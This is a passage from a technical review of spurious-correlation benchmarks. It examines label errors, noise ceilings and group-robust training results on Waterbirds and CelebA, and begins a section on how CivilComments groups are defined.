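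The cleaner images have not clearly led to better scores on Waterbirds. Yadav and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% for Noohdani's method, 88.4% for a method that edits the bird with a diffusion model, and 92.5% for their own. The three methods differ in many other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of composition quality. The test images are still the original composites, and a network trained on equally rough images might have an advantage on them. A more direct test would evaluate one trained network on the same test birds pasted twice, once with the original mask and once with the shrunken, blurred one. If the accuracy changed, the edges would be the likely reason.

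### Changing the species in the smallest group

The 56 training images of waterbirds on land have to represent all seventeen kinds of waterbird, with about three images for each, and they seem to do this poorly. In one of the group DRO models that Sagawa and colleagues trained, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in the test than in training, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group.

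Jo and colleagues deliberately enlarged the mismatch by restricting the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in the training set and to seabirds in the test set. They count the guillemot as a seabird. They changed the species mix only in this group, so a network still sees gulls and albatrosses during training, but only over water. It could therefore learn to recognize a mallard as a waterbird on any background but a gull only over water.

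They compared four existing methods with their own, all of which use group labels in training. The existing methods were group DRO, the training-only version of last-layer retraining, LISA (which blends pairs of training images that share a label or a background), and PDE (which starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data).

Their own method extends group DRO. It takes the network's representation of a training image just before the final layer, shifts it a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss, and trains the network on the shifted version. The limit for group g is

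ε(g) = ε / sqrt(n(g)),

where n(g) is the number of training images in the group and ε is a constant that the researcher chooses. With the standard group sizes, waterbirds on land get a limit about eight times that of landbirds on land. The idea is that a small sample is a less reliable guide to its group, so the network should also be right about a wider region around each example.

To choose ε without looking at the test seabirds, Jo and colleagues arranged the training images of each group along a line by similarity and held out the two ends in turn. Among the waterbirds, one end had mostly longer beaks and the other mostly shorter ones. The worst-group accuracies were:

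| Method | Original dataset | Labels corrected, species not shifted | Labels corrected, species shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| LISA | 89.2% | not reported | 79.1% |
| Last-layer retraining (training data only) | 90.2% | not reported | 89.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | not reported | 84.4% |
| Method of Jo and colleagues | 90.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |

LISA scored 10.1 points lower on the shifted dataset than on the original, PDE 5.9 lower and last-layer retraining 1.0 lower, while group DRO and the new method scored higher. The gains are misleading because, when Jo and colleagues built the shifted dataset, they also corrected the labels of the three species that break the rule. That correction alone raised group DRO by 3.5 points. Compared with their scores on the corrected but unshifted dataset, group DRO lost 2.4 points and the new method lost 1.4.

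No score on the corrected, unshifted dataset is available for the other three methods. If the correction had helped them as much as it helped group DRO, the shift would have lowered their scores by about 14 points for LISA, 9 for PDE and 4.5 for last-layer retraining. These are rough guesses, partly because Jo and colleagues took the three methods' original scores from earlier papers but ran the shifted experiments themselves, so some of the differences may come from training settings. PDE's shifted score also has a standard deviation of 4.6 points over only three runs.

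The comparison within the shifted dataset is safer, because the same people ran all five methods on the same images. The five scores lie within 1.6 points on the original dataset but are spread over 14.6 points on the shifted one, so methods that score similarly on the standard benchmark may perform quite differently when the rare group changes. Jo and colleagues designed the shift to suit the problem their method addresses, though, so tests on other within-group shifts that they didn't choose would be useful.

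They write that state-of-the-art methods "collapse" under such shifts. On Waterbirds, at most LISA collapsed, and group DRO held up fairly well. The word fits their CelebA experiment better, where group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8% when the blond men wore glasses only in the test set.

It is also unclear whether the accuracy losses on Waterbirds come from the background. Jo and colleagues show heat maps in which group DRO attended to a narrow part of the bird, or sometimes to the area behind it, while their own network covered the wings, beak or feet. But they picked images that group DRO got wrong and their method got right, so the maps don't show how common this difference is. A network may also fail on seabirds in a forest because it has learned seabirds less well than waterfowl. Comparing accuracy on the same seabirds over water and over land would help separate the two explanations,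 but the published scores cover only the worst group and the average.

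## Wrong labels and stray birds in Waterbirds

The corrected labels that Jo and colleagues used come from Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), whose paper *MaskTune* mainly presents a training method. They found that some of the background photographs in Waterbirds already contain birds, and that some landbirds are labelled "waterbird". They removed the images with stray birds by hand, corrected the species labels and released the result. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected data, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported.

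The evidence suggests that the corrections account for only part of the rise, although nobody has measured their effect directly for ERM. If they accounted for all of it, more than half of ERM's errors on the worst group would have come from bad data.

### Birds already in the background

Photographs of oceans and lakes sometimes show gulls or ducks. If a landbird is pasted onto such a photograph, the image shows both a landbird and a waterbird but is labeled only "landbird". Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give this example.

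The effect probably differs between groups. A duck swimming behind a pasted sparrow should lower accuracy on landbirds on water because it is evidence for the wrong answer, while the same duck behind a pasted pelican is evidence for the right one. Forest backgrounds probably matter less, because a bird among dense leaves is hard to see and is seldom a waterbird. Stray birds could therefore make a network look more dependent on the background than it is, since a network that labels the sparrow image "waterbird" may have recognized the duck.

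How often this happens is unclear. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't say how many images they removed, or whether a second bird of the same class was enough to remove an image, so anyone who wants the same cleaned dataset has to download their copy.

### Three songbirds among the waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say the wrong labels arose because some species have similar names. Jo and colleagues identify the species as the western wood-pewee, a small flycatcher; the eastern towhee, a large sparrow; and the western meadowlark, a songbird of open grassland.

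All three names contain the letters "tern". The rule counts terns as waterbirds, and a script that searched species names for "tern", ignoring capitals, would also match anything called "western" or "eastern". It would match the western gull and the western grebe too, but those are waterbirds anyway. Neither team confirms this explanation from the script, so it remains an inference, but it fits all three species and it is hard to think of another.

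CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the error affects roughly 180 images, or 1.5% of the dataset. The error matters because these images are all in the smaller class rather than spread over both. The table below gives estimates of how many are in each part of the data, assuming that the three species have an average number of photographs and that their backgrounds are as random as those of the other birds.

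| Part of the data | Images labelled "waterbird" | Songbirds among them (estimate) | Songbirds in the group "waterbirds on land" (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,113 | 72 | 4 of 56 |
| Validation | 266 | 18 | 9 of 133 |
| Test | 1,284 | 87 | 43 of 642 |

So nearly 7% of the "waterbirds" in each part are songbirds. In the test set, if a towhee labeled "waterbird" appears in a forest, a network that recognizes the towhee is marked wrong, and so is one that uses only the trees. If the towhee appears over a lake, the network that recognizes it is still marked wrong, but one that relies on the water is marked right.

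### Errors inherited from CUB

Waterbirds also inherits any mistakes in the CUB photographs and their labels. Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, a study of how networks tell similar species apart, cite an earlier finding that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. They obtained the corrected labels and built a cleaned version, CUB++. They dropped 119 training and 133 test photographs whose correct species was not among CUB's 200. Every method they tried scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher on the cleaned data.

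Most of the errors should not carry over to Waterbirds, where an error rate of 4% would be serious. A mistaken species produces a wrong label there only if it swaps a waterbird for a landbird or the reverse. People usually confuse species that look alike, such as two gulls or two sparrows, and a herring gull labeled "California gull" is still a waterbird. Many of the photographs that Anderson and colleagues dropped also have the right label in Waterbirds, since a gull from a species outside CUB's list is still a waterbird.

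Anderson and colleagues were studying species and had no reason to count labels that confused landbirds with waterbirds. If one error in ten did so, about 23 of the 5,794 test photographs would be affected. Even if all of them were landbirds labelled as waterbirds, only about 12 would be in the group of 642 waterbirds on land, compared with about 43 from the three songbird species. The true figure is probably lower, and anyone with the corrected labels could work it out by applying the waterbird rule to both the original and corrected species names.

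The rule itself also puts some birds in a debatable class. Kingfishers are not on its list of waterbirds, so they count as landbirds, although many of them live beside rivers and dive for fish. This is a choice about how to define a waterbird rather than a labeling mistake, and a network can learn it from the training images. It may still make the task harder, because the network has to class a long-billed, fish-eating bird as a landbird. Some errors that seem to come from relying on the background could be due to the difficulty of classifying birds like these.

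Technically, the songbird error is also a consistent rule, since the three species have the same wrong label everywhere. It differs in that nobody would defend it, and a network that learns what waterbirds look like can't infer it from that.

### How high a score can go

If about 43 of the 642 test images in each waterbird group are songbirds, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score about 93% in both groups. This is the noise ceiling for the benchmark as released, not counting errors inherited from CUB.

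The best method in Qiao and colleagues' comparison has already reached that level, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.0%. A method that scores 93% on the released labels is either making almost no mistakes or getting credit for some wrong answers that match wrong labels, and worst-group accuracy does not distinguish the two.

The second possibility is realistic, because the training set contains about 24 images of each of the three species, all with the same wrong label, and a network can learn to recognize a species from that many. Anderson and colleagues trained a plain ResNet-50 on CUB's species labels five times, with about 30 photographs per species, and all five networks classified 73% of the test photographs correctly. A network trained on only two classes is less likely to learn individual species, but it could still learn to associate a meadowlark's yellow breast with the waterbird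 label.

Jo and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their own method scored 95.1% with corrected labels and 90.8% with the original ones, and group DRO scored 94.1% and 90.6%. If the corrected scores are the true accuracies and 6.8% of the original labels are wrong, independently of the networks' mistakes, the formula for label noise predicts scores of 89.0% and 88.1% on the original labels. Both methods scored about two points higher than predicted, as they would if they had learned part of the labeling error. This is weak evidence because each score has a sampling error of about one point and the worst group may differ between the two versions.

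### Did the correction add twenty points?

The 60% and the 80.8% come from networks trained separately by different teams. In their main text, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give batch sizes and learning rates for the other datasets in the same set of experiments but not for Waterbirds. Training settings alone can change the ERM score a lot, as happened when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

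Most later ERM runs score well above 60%. Wei and colleagues obtained the dataset as Sagawa and colleagues describe, trained a ResNet-50 five times, and report 70.65%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The table compares the corrected result of 80.8% with six published ERM scores on Waterbirds.

| Source of the ERM score | Worst-group accuracy | Apparent gain from correction |
|---|---|---|
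| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | 21 points |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 18 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 12 points |
| Wei and colleagues | 70.65% | 10 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 8 points |
| Qiao and colleagues | 74.9% | 6 points |

The apparent gain is anywhere from 6 to 21 points, depending on whose baseline one uses.

Correcting the test labels can explain only part of this rise. A network that scores 60% on the 642 waterbirds on land gets 385 images right. If all 43 songbirds in that group are among its errors, which is the most favorable case for the correction, removing them leaves 385 right answers out of 599, or 64%. So correcting the test labels adds at most about four points to a score of 60%. The same calculation raises Wei and colleagues' 70.65% to at most 76%. The rest of the rise to 80.8% must come from the removal of stray birds, the corrected training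 labels, or different training settings.

Correcting the training labels could weaken the correlation between background and label, as well as remove noise. About 68 of the 72 songbirds in the training set are pasted onto water, because the script treated them as waterbirds. If the correction changed their labels and left the images alone, they became landbirds on water, and that minority group grew from 184 images to about 250. ERM should then do better on this group even if the wrong labels had never misled it.

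The average accuracy also suggests that the training differed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report 94.0% for ERM on the corrected data, whereas Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% on the original and Wei and colleagues 98.1%. Correcting labels should not lower the average. Either Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues computed it differently, perhaps as a plain average over the balanced test set, or their network traded some accuracy on the common groups for accuracy on the rare ones.

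The cleanest comparison is between results from the same team using the same method on both versions. Jo and colleagues report gains of about four points for their own method and for group DRO, but no result for ERM on the corrected, unshifted data, so its gain is unknown. ERM could gain more than the other two methods, since they use group labels in training to counter the background cue, while ERM has no such protection when towhees in the training set are labeled as waterbirds and shown on lakes.

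Group DRO's scores on "corrected Waterbirds" are also hard to compare between papers. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reran Group DRO on their corrected data and got 89.3%, with a spread of 3.1 points. Jo and colleagues got 94.1% on theirs, and Wei and colleagues got 89.85% on uncorrected data. The two corrected datasets probably differ, since Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed images as well as relabelling species, while Jo and colleagues describe only relabelling. But training settings and chance are likelier causes of the gap of almost five points, because a cleaner dataset should not give a lower score and the gap is larger than the gain Jo and colleagues measured from correction.

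Comparisons within one paper are safer. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' method hides the image regions that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network for one more pass. On their corrected data, it scored 86.4%, against 80.8% for ERM. That 5.6-point gain doesn't depend on the 60% figure. Comparing their 86.4% with another paper's result on the original labels would be misleading, because correcting the labels may by itself raise the score by several points.

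A direct test would be to train the same ERM network several times on the original training labels and several times on the corrected ones, then score all the networks on the corrected test set. Leaving the stray birds in for one set of runs would separate their effect from the effect of the labels.

### Still in use, and the noise that researchers add

There seems to be no count of how many recent papers use the uncorrected dataset. But you can tell from the group sizes in a paper, because relabelling the songbirds would change them. A paper that lists 56 waterbirds on land in the training set and 642 in the test set is using the released labels. Mussard and colleagues (2025) gave a total of 831 waterbirds on land, which matches the released figure (56 + 133 + 642). Jo and colleagues knew about the error but still used the original labels for their main comparison with other methods. That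 is understandable, because most older scores exist only for those labels and can't be converted.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, cite the audit as evidence that wrong labels occur naturally in these benchmarks. They too report standard results on the original Waterbirds, and then add noise of their own by flipping each training label with a fixed probability. Worst-group accuracy fell steeply for most methods:

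| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

AFR refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. POTER is the paper's own method.

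Their explanation for the losses is that many methods look for minority examples among those with a high loss, which a wrong label also produces, and so give extra weight to mislabelled examples. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds would turn about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into "waterbirds on land", next to about 50 real ones. If the groups follow the flipped labels, seven in eight members of the smallest group would then be landbirds, compared with about one in fifteen in the released data.

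POTER avoids using the loss. It takes validation images from the minority groups as a reference and computes the cheapest way to shift the weight of the training set onto them. Moving weight between two images costs more the further apart they are in a pretrained network's representation, and weight can't move between classes. Each training image gets a score f, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Its weight in training is then proportional to

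exp(−f / τ),

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird in a forest that has been given the label "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so its f is high and its weight low.

This works on flipped labels because POTER assumes that the validation labels are right. But the original Waterbirds labels are wrong for the same three species in training, validation and test, so about nine of the 133 reference images of waterbirds on land are probably songbirds. A training towhee in a forest would look like some of them and could get a high weight. The experiments therefore show that POTER copes with random mistakes in the training labels, but not whether it would help with the mislabeled towhees.

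## CelebA: blond hair, gender, and unreliable attribute labels

CelebA's labels can be checked only against the photographs, whereas readers can find wrong labels in Waterbirds by comparing the species names with the rule that sorts them into waterbirds and landbirds. The CelebA labels record annotators' judgments of the faces, and the dataset's creators published almost nothing about who the annotators were.

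### Forty attributes and four groups

Ziwei Liu, Ping Luo and colleagues (2015) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*; they are a different team from the Liu and colleagues of *Just Train Twice*. The dataset contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, about twenty each, collected from online media. Each photograph is labeled yes or no for forty attributes. Most of these describe the face, hair, makeup, accessories or age, and the forty include "Male" and "Attractive".

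CelebA's creators say only that "a professional labeling company" did the labelling. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, note that this doesn't explain how the workers decided on labels or how consistent they were. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, add that there is little information about who assigned the gender labels or how they handled ambiguous cases.

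The official split has 162,770 photographs for training, 19,867 for validation and 19,962 for testing. Each person should appear in only one part, so a network can't do well on the test by remembering a face. But *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that some people in the face datasets it examined, including CelebA, have several identities because their names are spelled in different ways, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

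CelebA has about twenty photographs per person, which also makes the test less precise than it looks. The ±4.7-point margin for blond men in the test set assumes independent samples, so it is too narrow if many of the photographs show the same few men.

Sagawa and colleagues turned CelebA into a benchmark by taking "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the spurious attribute. They call everyone who isn't blond "dark", which includes people who are grey, red-haired or bald. The group sizes usually quoted for the training set add up to exactly 162,770:

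| Group | Training photographs | Share of that gender |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 76% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 24% |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 98% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 2% |

### A rare class and a rare combination

Nearly all the men in CelebA have dark hair, but so do three quarters of the women, so "blond" is never the better guess from gender alone. In Waterbirds, each background predicts a different class, since 85% of the training birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of those on land are landbirds.

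A network can therefore fail on blond men partly because they are men and partly because blond hair is rare in everyone. A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose a classifier wants to make as few errors as possible. It should call a person blond only if the hair in the picture is more than R times as likely to belong to a blond person as to a dark-haired one, where

R = number of dark-haired people / number of blond people.

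For the whole training set, R is 5.7. A classifier that ignores gender should use this threshold for everyone, and it reflects only how rare blond hair is. A classifier that uses gender should use the ratio within each gender, which is 3.1 for women and 48 for men. It therefore needs about fifteen times as much evidence to call a man blond as to call a woman blond.

Giving blond photographs more weight in training, so that the two classes count equally, divides every threshold by 5.7, to 0.55 for women and 8.4 for men. The rarity of blond photographs no longer matters, but the fifteenfold difference between men and women remains. Gender also becomes a cue in both directions, because the classifier should now label a woman blond unless her hair suggests otherwise. The calculation assumes that hair looks the same on men and women, and real networks don't follow the ideal rule exactly.

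Bell and colleagues propose a measure, K, of the difficulty that a spurious correlation adds to a task. They train one network with ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. K is the logarithm of how much more probable the correct labels in the worst test group are under the second network than under the first. CelebA has the highest K of their benchmarks, at 2.39, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds, and they conclude that the spurious correlation dominates the CelebA task. When they artificially strengthened the correlation in CelebA, K rose, as it should. But weighting by group size corrects for the rarity of blond hair as well as for gender, so some of CelebA's high K probably comes from the rare class.

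Hair is a third possible cause. Men usually have shorter hair, so there is less of it to judge in a photograph. *Attention IoU* (2025) cites earlier work that found hair length and the visible area of hair to be hidden biases in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues could put the same kinds of bird on both backgrounds in Waterbirds, but nobody matched the blond men in CelebA with the blond women. A network that had learned nothing about gender might therefore still do worse on blond men.

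### Lipstick in place of gender

A network can infer gender from many visible features. Across all 202,599 photographs, Park and He found that "Male" has a correlation of −0.789 with "Wearing Lipstick" and −0.667 with "Heavy Makeup". When they grouped attributes that tend to go together, "Male" fell into a cluster with neckties and labels for facial hair, ageing and body size. A network could be using any mixture of these features as its cue.

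Group DRO requires the cue to be specified in advance, but in practice someone may only have a rough idea of it. Sagawa and colleagues tested this case by replacing the gender labels with lipstick labels and four attributes they considered irrelevant: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five attributes and the hair label, each with two values, make 2^6 = 64 groups, and they trained the model to minimize the worst loss among them. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM, all with a strong ℓ2 penalty.

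Grouping by lipstick thus recovered most of the gain. The 7.8-point drop is about two standard errors if the blond men were the worst group both times, so its size is uncertain, but there are good reasons to expect some drop. A correlation of −0.789 means roughly that four in five women and hardly any men have the lipstick label. If blond women are like other women, about 4,600 of them lack the label and are grouped with the 1,387 blond men. Men then make up less than a quarter of the "blond, no lipstick" photographs, and a network can lower its training loss on that group partly by doing better on women.

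The extra attributes may also have hurt the results, because they split the data into very small groups. In a sample of about 10,000 photographs that Wu and colleagues examined, about 5% were labeled as having eyeglasses and 7% as having a double chin. If the two are unrelated, only about 80 of the 24,267 blond training photographs have both labels, and the other three attributes divide these among eight groups. Group DRO may put a lot of weight on a group of ten photographs that has nothing to do with gender. However, given the cluster that Park and He found, a double chin may be correlated with gender, and the finer groups may have helped by isolating some of the men.

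The result is encouraging for practitioners who know of an attribute closely related to the cue, but less informative for those who don't, because lipstick is one of the best proxies for gender in CelebA.

### What the label audits found

The benchmark depends on the accuracy of two labels, blond hair and gender. Most audits of CelebA cover all forty attributes, and the results for these two differ a lot from the average.

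For *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people check 100 randomly chosen photographs for each attribute, 50 that CelebA labels "yes" and 50 that it labels "no". CelebA's labels matched their judgments 85% of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label all forty attributes on 1,000 random photographs. They also compared the labels within 5,068 pairs of duplicates, in which the same picture had entered the dataset twice, sometimes with different brightness or other edits. For each of twelve attributes, two people labelled at least 500 photographs that CelebA marks as having the attribute and at least 500 that it marks as lacking it, settled their disagreements, and counted how often CelebA's label was wrong.

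| Check | Blond hair | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that evaluators rejected, of 100 (Terhörst and colleagues) | 6 | 0 |
| Photographs on which two annotators disagreed, of 1,000 (Wu and colleagues) | 101 | 23 |
| Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels, of 5,068 (Wu and colleagues) | 112 | 12 |
| Wrong among the "yes" labels (Wu and colleagues) | not tested | 4.2% |
| Wrong among the "no" labels (Wu and colleagues) | not tested | 0.18% |

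The error rate for blond hair is missing because Wu and colleagues measured error rates only for attributes on which the two annotators agreed for at least 95% of the photographs. They agreed on 89.9% for blond hair, which is better than for brown hair (71.6%) or high cheekbones, where agreement was no better than chance.

An agreement of 90% is less reassuring when only about 15% of people are blond. If each annotator marked 150 of the 1,000 photographs as blond and they disagreed on 101, they agreed on only about 100 blond people. Each would have left out about a third of the people the other called blond. The annotators saw cropped faces, which may have hidden some of the hair, so people who saw the whole picture might agree more often.

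The duplicates are a stricter test because both copies show the same hair. Wu and colleagues divide the number of contradictory pairs by the number expected from random labelling, which is 2p(1 − p) times the number of pairs, where p is the share of "yes" labels. For blond hair, p is 15.8%, so random labelling would produce about 1,350 contradictory pairs. There were 112, which gives an inconsistency of 0.083, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. Gender has the lowest inconsistency of all the attributes, at 0.005.

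In each contradictory pair, however, only one copy is labelled blond. The duplicates include 1,606 copies labelled blond, and for 7% of these the other copy is not. One of the two labels in each such pair must be wrong, unless editing changed the apparent colour of the hair. Comparing duplicates can't reveal a mistake that the labellers made on both copies.

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have at least one wrong label, and concludes that CelebA may not be suitable as a general benchmark for classification with rare classes. The estimate matters less for the hair benchmark than it may seem, because with forty labels per image, an independent error rate of only 1% per label would give about a third of the images at least one mistake. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* describes the gender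 and age labels as often incorrect. For gender, that doesn't fit well with the duplicates, or with the 100 photographs on which Terhörst and colleagues found no error. They caution that their figures are only indicators, and even if 4% of men were mislabeled, a sample of 50 men would contain no errors about one time in eight.

### Wrong labels among the blond men

Even a 0.5% error rate, half the rate considered earlier, would matter for the smallest group. If 0.5% of the 66,874 dark-haired men were mislabeled "blond", they would number 334, or 24% of the 1,387 "blond men". The same rate among dark-haired women would account for 358 of the 22,880 "blond women", or 1.6%. The table gives the result for several hypothetical rates, and the noise ceiling for the blond men if the test labels were equally bad.

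| Dark-haired people mislabelled as blond | Wrong labels among "blond women" | Wrong labels among "blond men" | Noise ceiling for "blond men" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 24% | 76% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 48% | 52% |

The audits suggest that rates of this order are possible. Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators rejected three of the 50 blond labels they checked, or 6%. At that rate, about 1,460 of the 24,267 blond labels in the training set would be wrong, which is equal to about 1% of the dark-haired people. The duplicates give a separate estimate of 1.3%, if the labels of the two copies were independent and every contradiction came from a dark-haired person labeled blond. The true rate should be lower, since some contradictions must come from blond people not labeled blond.

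Neither estimate is specific to men, though, and most of the errors are probably in photos of women. People tend to disagree about highlights, dyed hair and light brown hair, especially when the hair is long. If dark-haired women were four times as likely as dark-haired men to be mislabeled blond, the 1,460 errors would include about 275 men, or 20% of the group. The sample is also tiny, and three errors in 50 are compatible with any error rate from about 2% to 16%.

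Published scores provide an indirect test of the 0.5% error rate in the example. All six methods in Qiao and colleagues' comparison have a worst-group accuracy of at least 87% on CelebA, so their predictions match at least 87% of the test labels for blond men. If the wrong labels had nothing to do with how the men look, no more than about 13% of them could be wrong, which corresponds to mislabeling less than 0.3% of dark-haired men. On that assumption, 0.5% is too high.

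But the assumption may be false, and another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how. They corrected the labels for the CelebA attribute "mouth slightly open" and estimated that 21% of the "no" labels and 2% of the "yes" labels were wrong, or about 12% overall. Networks that could not predict the mistakes would have scored at most 88% on the original test labels, but four networks trained on the original labels all scored about 94%. The same networks scored only 85% to 86% on corrected test labels because they had learned the labellers' mistakes along with the task.

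Something similar could happen with hair. A man with sandy or greying hair is more likely to be wrongly labelled blond than a man with black hair. Training methods that give extra weight to blond men also make a network more likely to call a man with sandy or greying hair blond, and that prediction would count as correct wherever the label is wrong in the same way. A score of 88% is therefore possible even if more than 12% of the labels are wrong.

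### Women in the group of blond men

Errors in the gender label can also affect the blond men group. If 4.2% of the training images labeled male show women, there are about 2,870 such images. If 24% of those women are blond, about 690 of the images labeled as blond men would show women, which is half the group.

This estimate is almost certainly too high. If labellers had wrongly marked 4.2% of the male-labelled photographs, each independently, about 190 of the 4,488 male-labelled copies among the duplicates should have had a matching copy labelled female. Wu and colleagues found twelve. Either the mistakes repeat across copies, as they would if somebody assigned gender once per person, or the sample of 500 men had an unusual number of errors. At the error rate the duplicates suggest, about 0.3%, some 45 of the blond men, or 3%, would be women.

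The two kinds of label error have opposite effects on the score for blond men. When a dark-haired man is labeled blond, a network that classifies his hair correctly is marked wrong, which lowers the score. When a blond woman is labeled male, the network easily classifies her as blond, which raises the score. If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, they could offset each other and leave the score fairly accurate.

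Label errors are unlikely to explain the failure of standard training, however. Even if 24% of the blond men's labels were wrong and every one counted as an error for the network, the most favourable case for it, removing those images would raise ERM's accuracy on blond men in *Just Train Twice* only from 47.2% to 62%. That is still 27 points below its accuracy on blond women. Nearly half the group's labels would have to be wrong to close the gap.

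No one seems to have published a check of the photographs labeled as blond men. The test set has only about 180 of them, and two people could label the hair and gender in each one in an afternoon, with dark-haired men mixed in so that the labelers don't know what to expect. The 1,387 training photographs would take perhaps a few days. Software should not choose which photographs to check. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) proposes algorithms that rank examples by how likely their labels are to be wrong, using confident learning, which looks for examples where a trained classifier confidently disagrees with the label. On CelebA, a classifier that relies on gender would confidently disagree with the labels of many men who really are blond.

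An inspection should also sample the men labelled dark-haired, because some of them may be blond. Labellers may have been less willing to call short, light hair blond on a man than to call the same shade blond on a woman. There is no direct evidence of this for hair, but Park and He found that another label, "Attractive", does depend on gender. Women have it more often than men, yet a set of traits linked to age and masculinity lowers a woman's odds of getting it much more than a man's. If labellers treated hair colour similarly, part of the benchmark's correlation between blond hair and gender comes from the labelling rather than from the celebrities' actual hair colour.

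### The objection to the gender label

Some researchers would object to the benchmark even if its labels were accurate. CelebA's "Male" attribute records an annotator's yes-or-no judgment of a stranger's face. Bell and colleagues write that a task built on it reinforces views about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and they state their "firm view" that researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* calls many of CelebA's categories subjective or harmful and argues that such datasets are not appropriate for evaluating bias.

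Part of the objection concerns what the label measures. Park and He keep using the attribute but call it perceived sex, write of "female-perceived" and "male-perceived" faces, and draw no conclusions about people's own gender identities or biological sex. Researchers who use the hair benchmark could do the same. Perceived gender is arguably the right thing for them to measure, because a network's only input is the photograph, so any gender cue it uses must come from how people look.

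Better wording doesn't answer the ethical objection. Annotators rarely disagree about who looks male, but Bell and colleagues are concerned that the benchmark presents that judgement as a fact about the person, and that every new paper repeats it. A person who doesn't fit either category still gets one of the two labels. The benchmark also doesn't need gender to test whether networks rely on a cue, since another cue would work as well if it were equally strong and reliably labelled.

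### Reasons for keeping it, and possible replacements

*Attention IoU* describes CelebA as one of the most widely used benchmarks for methods that reduce bias, despite its flaws. New methods need to be tested on it to be compared with older results. Dropping it would also leave Waterbirds, whose images are composites, as the only image benchmark of the three.

CelebA does well by Bell and colleagues' criteria, and they recommend against it only because of its gender label. They don't reject it as invalid, and it separates methods better than Waterbirds does. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods is 13.9 points on CelebA and 5.3 on Waterbirds.

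These are reasonable grounds for continuing to use CelebA to detect large failures, such as ERM's, but much weaker grounds for ranking the best methods, because the number of wrong labels among the blond men in the test set could easily be larger than the five or so photographs that separate those methods.

Changing the cue would be technically simple, because Sagawa and colleagues released scripts that let users choose a different spurious attribute for CelebA, but a good replacement is hard to find. Eyeglasses have very reliable labels, with three disagreements in 1,000 photographs, but no obvious reason to correlate with hair colour. Lipstick and heavy makeup do correlate with hair colour, but mainly because they correlate with gender, and their labels are less consistent than the gender labels.

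New labels are another option. Terhörst and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA and used it to label 3.3 million photographs from another collection, keeping only the labels the classifier was confident about. When their evaluators checked 100 of the resulting labels for blond hair, they found no errors. With so many photographs, the collection should contain far more blond men than CelebA. But a classifier trained on CelebA may itself rely on gender, so it might confidently label blond men as dark-haired or be too uncertain to label their hair at all. A benchmark built on its labels could therefore miss many blond men, the cases it needs most, and its gender labels would still come from a classifier trained to reproduce the outside annotators' judgement.

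## CivilComments: identity mentions and the definition of groups

CivilComments annotators only had to note which identities a comment mentions, while CelebA's had to judge a stranger's gender from a photograph. But the groups in CivilComments are harder to define than CelebA's, because one comment can mention several identities or none. Researchers have grouped the comments in several ways, and a model's worst-group accuracy can change with the grouping.

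### From a comment platform to a benchmark

The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that has since closed. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million of them with crowdworkers' ratings in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The team worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and tested its bias metrics on Perspective API, a public service that scores text for toxicity. Raters marked each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", with toxic defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. By this test, 8% of the comments were toxic.

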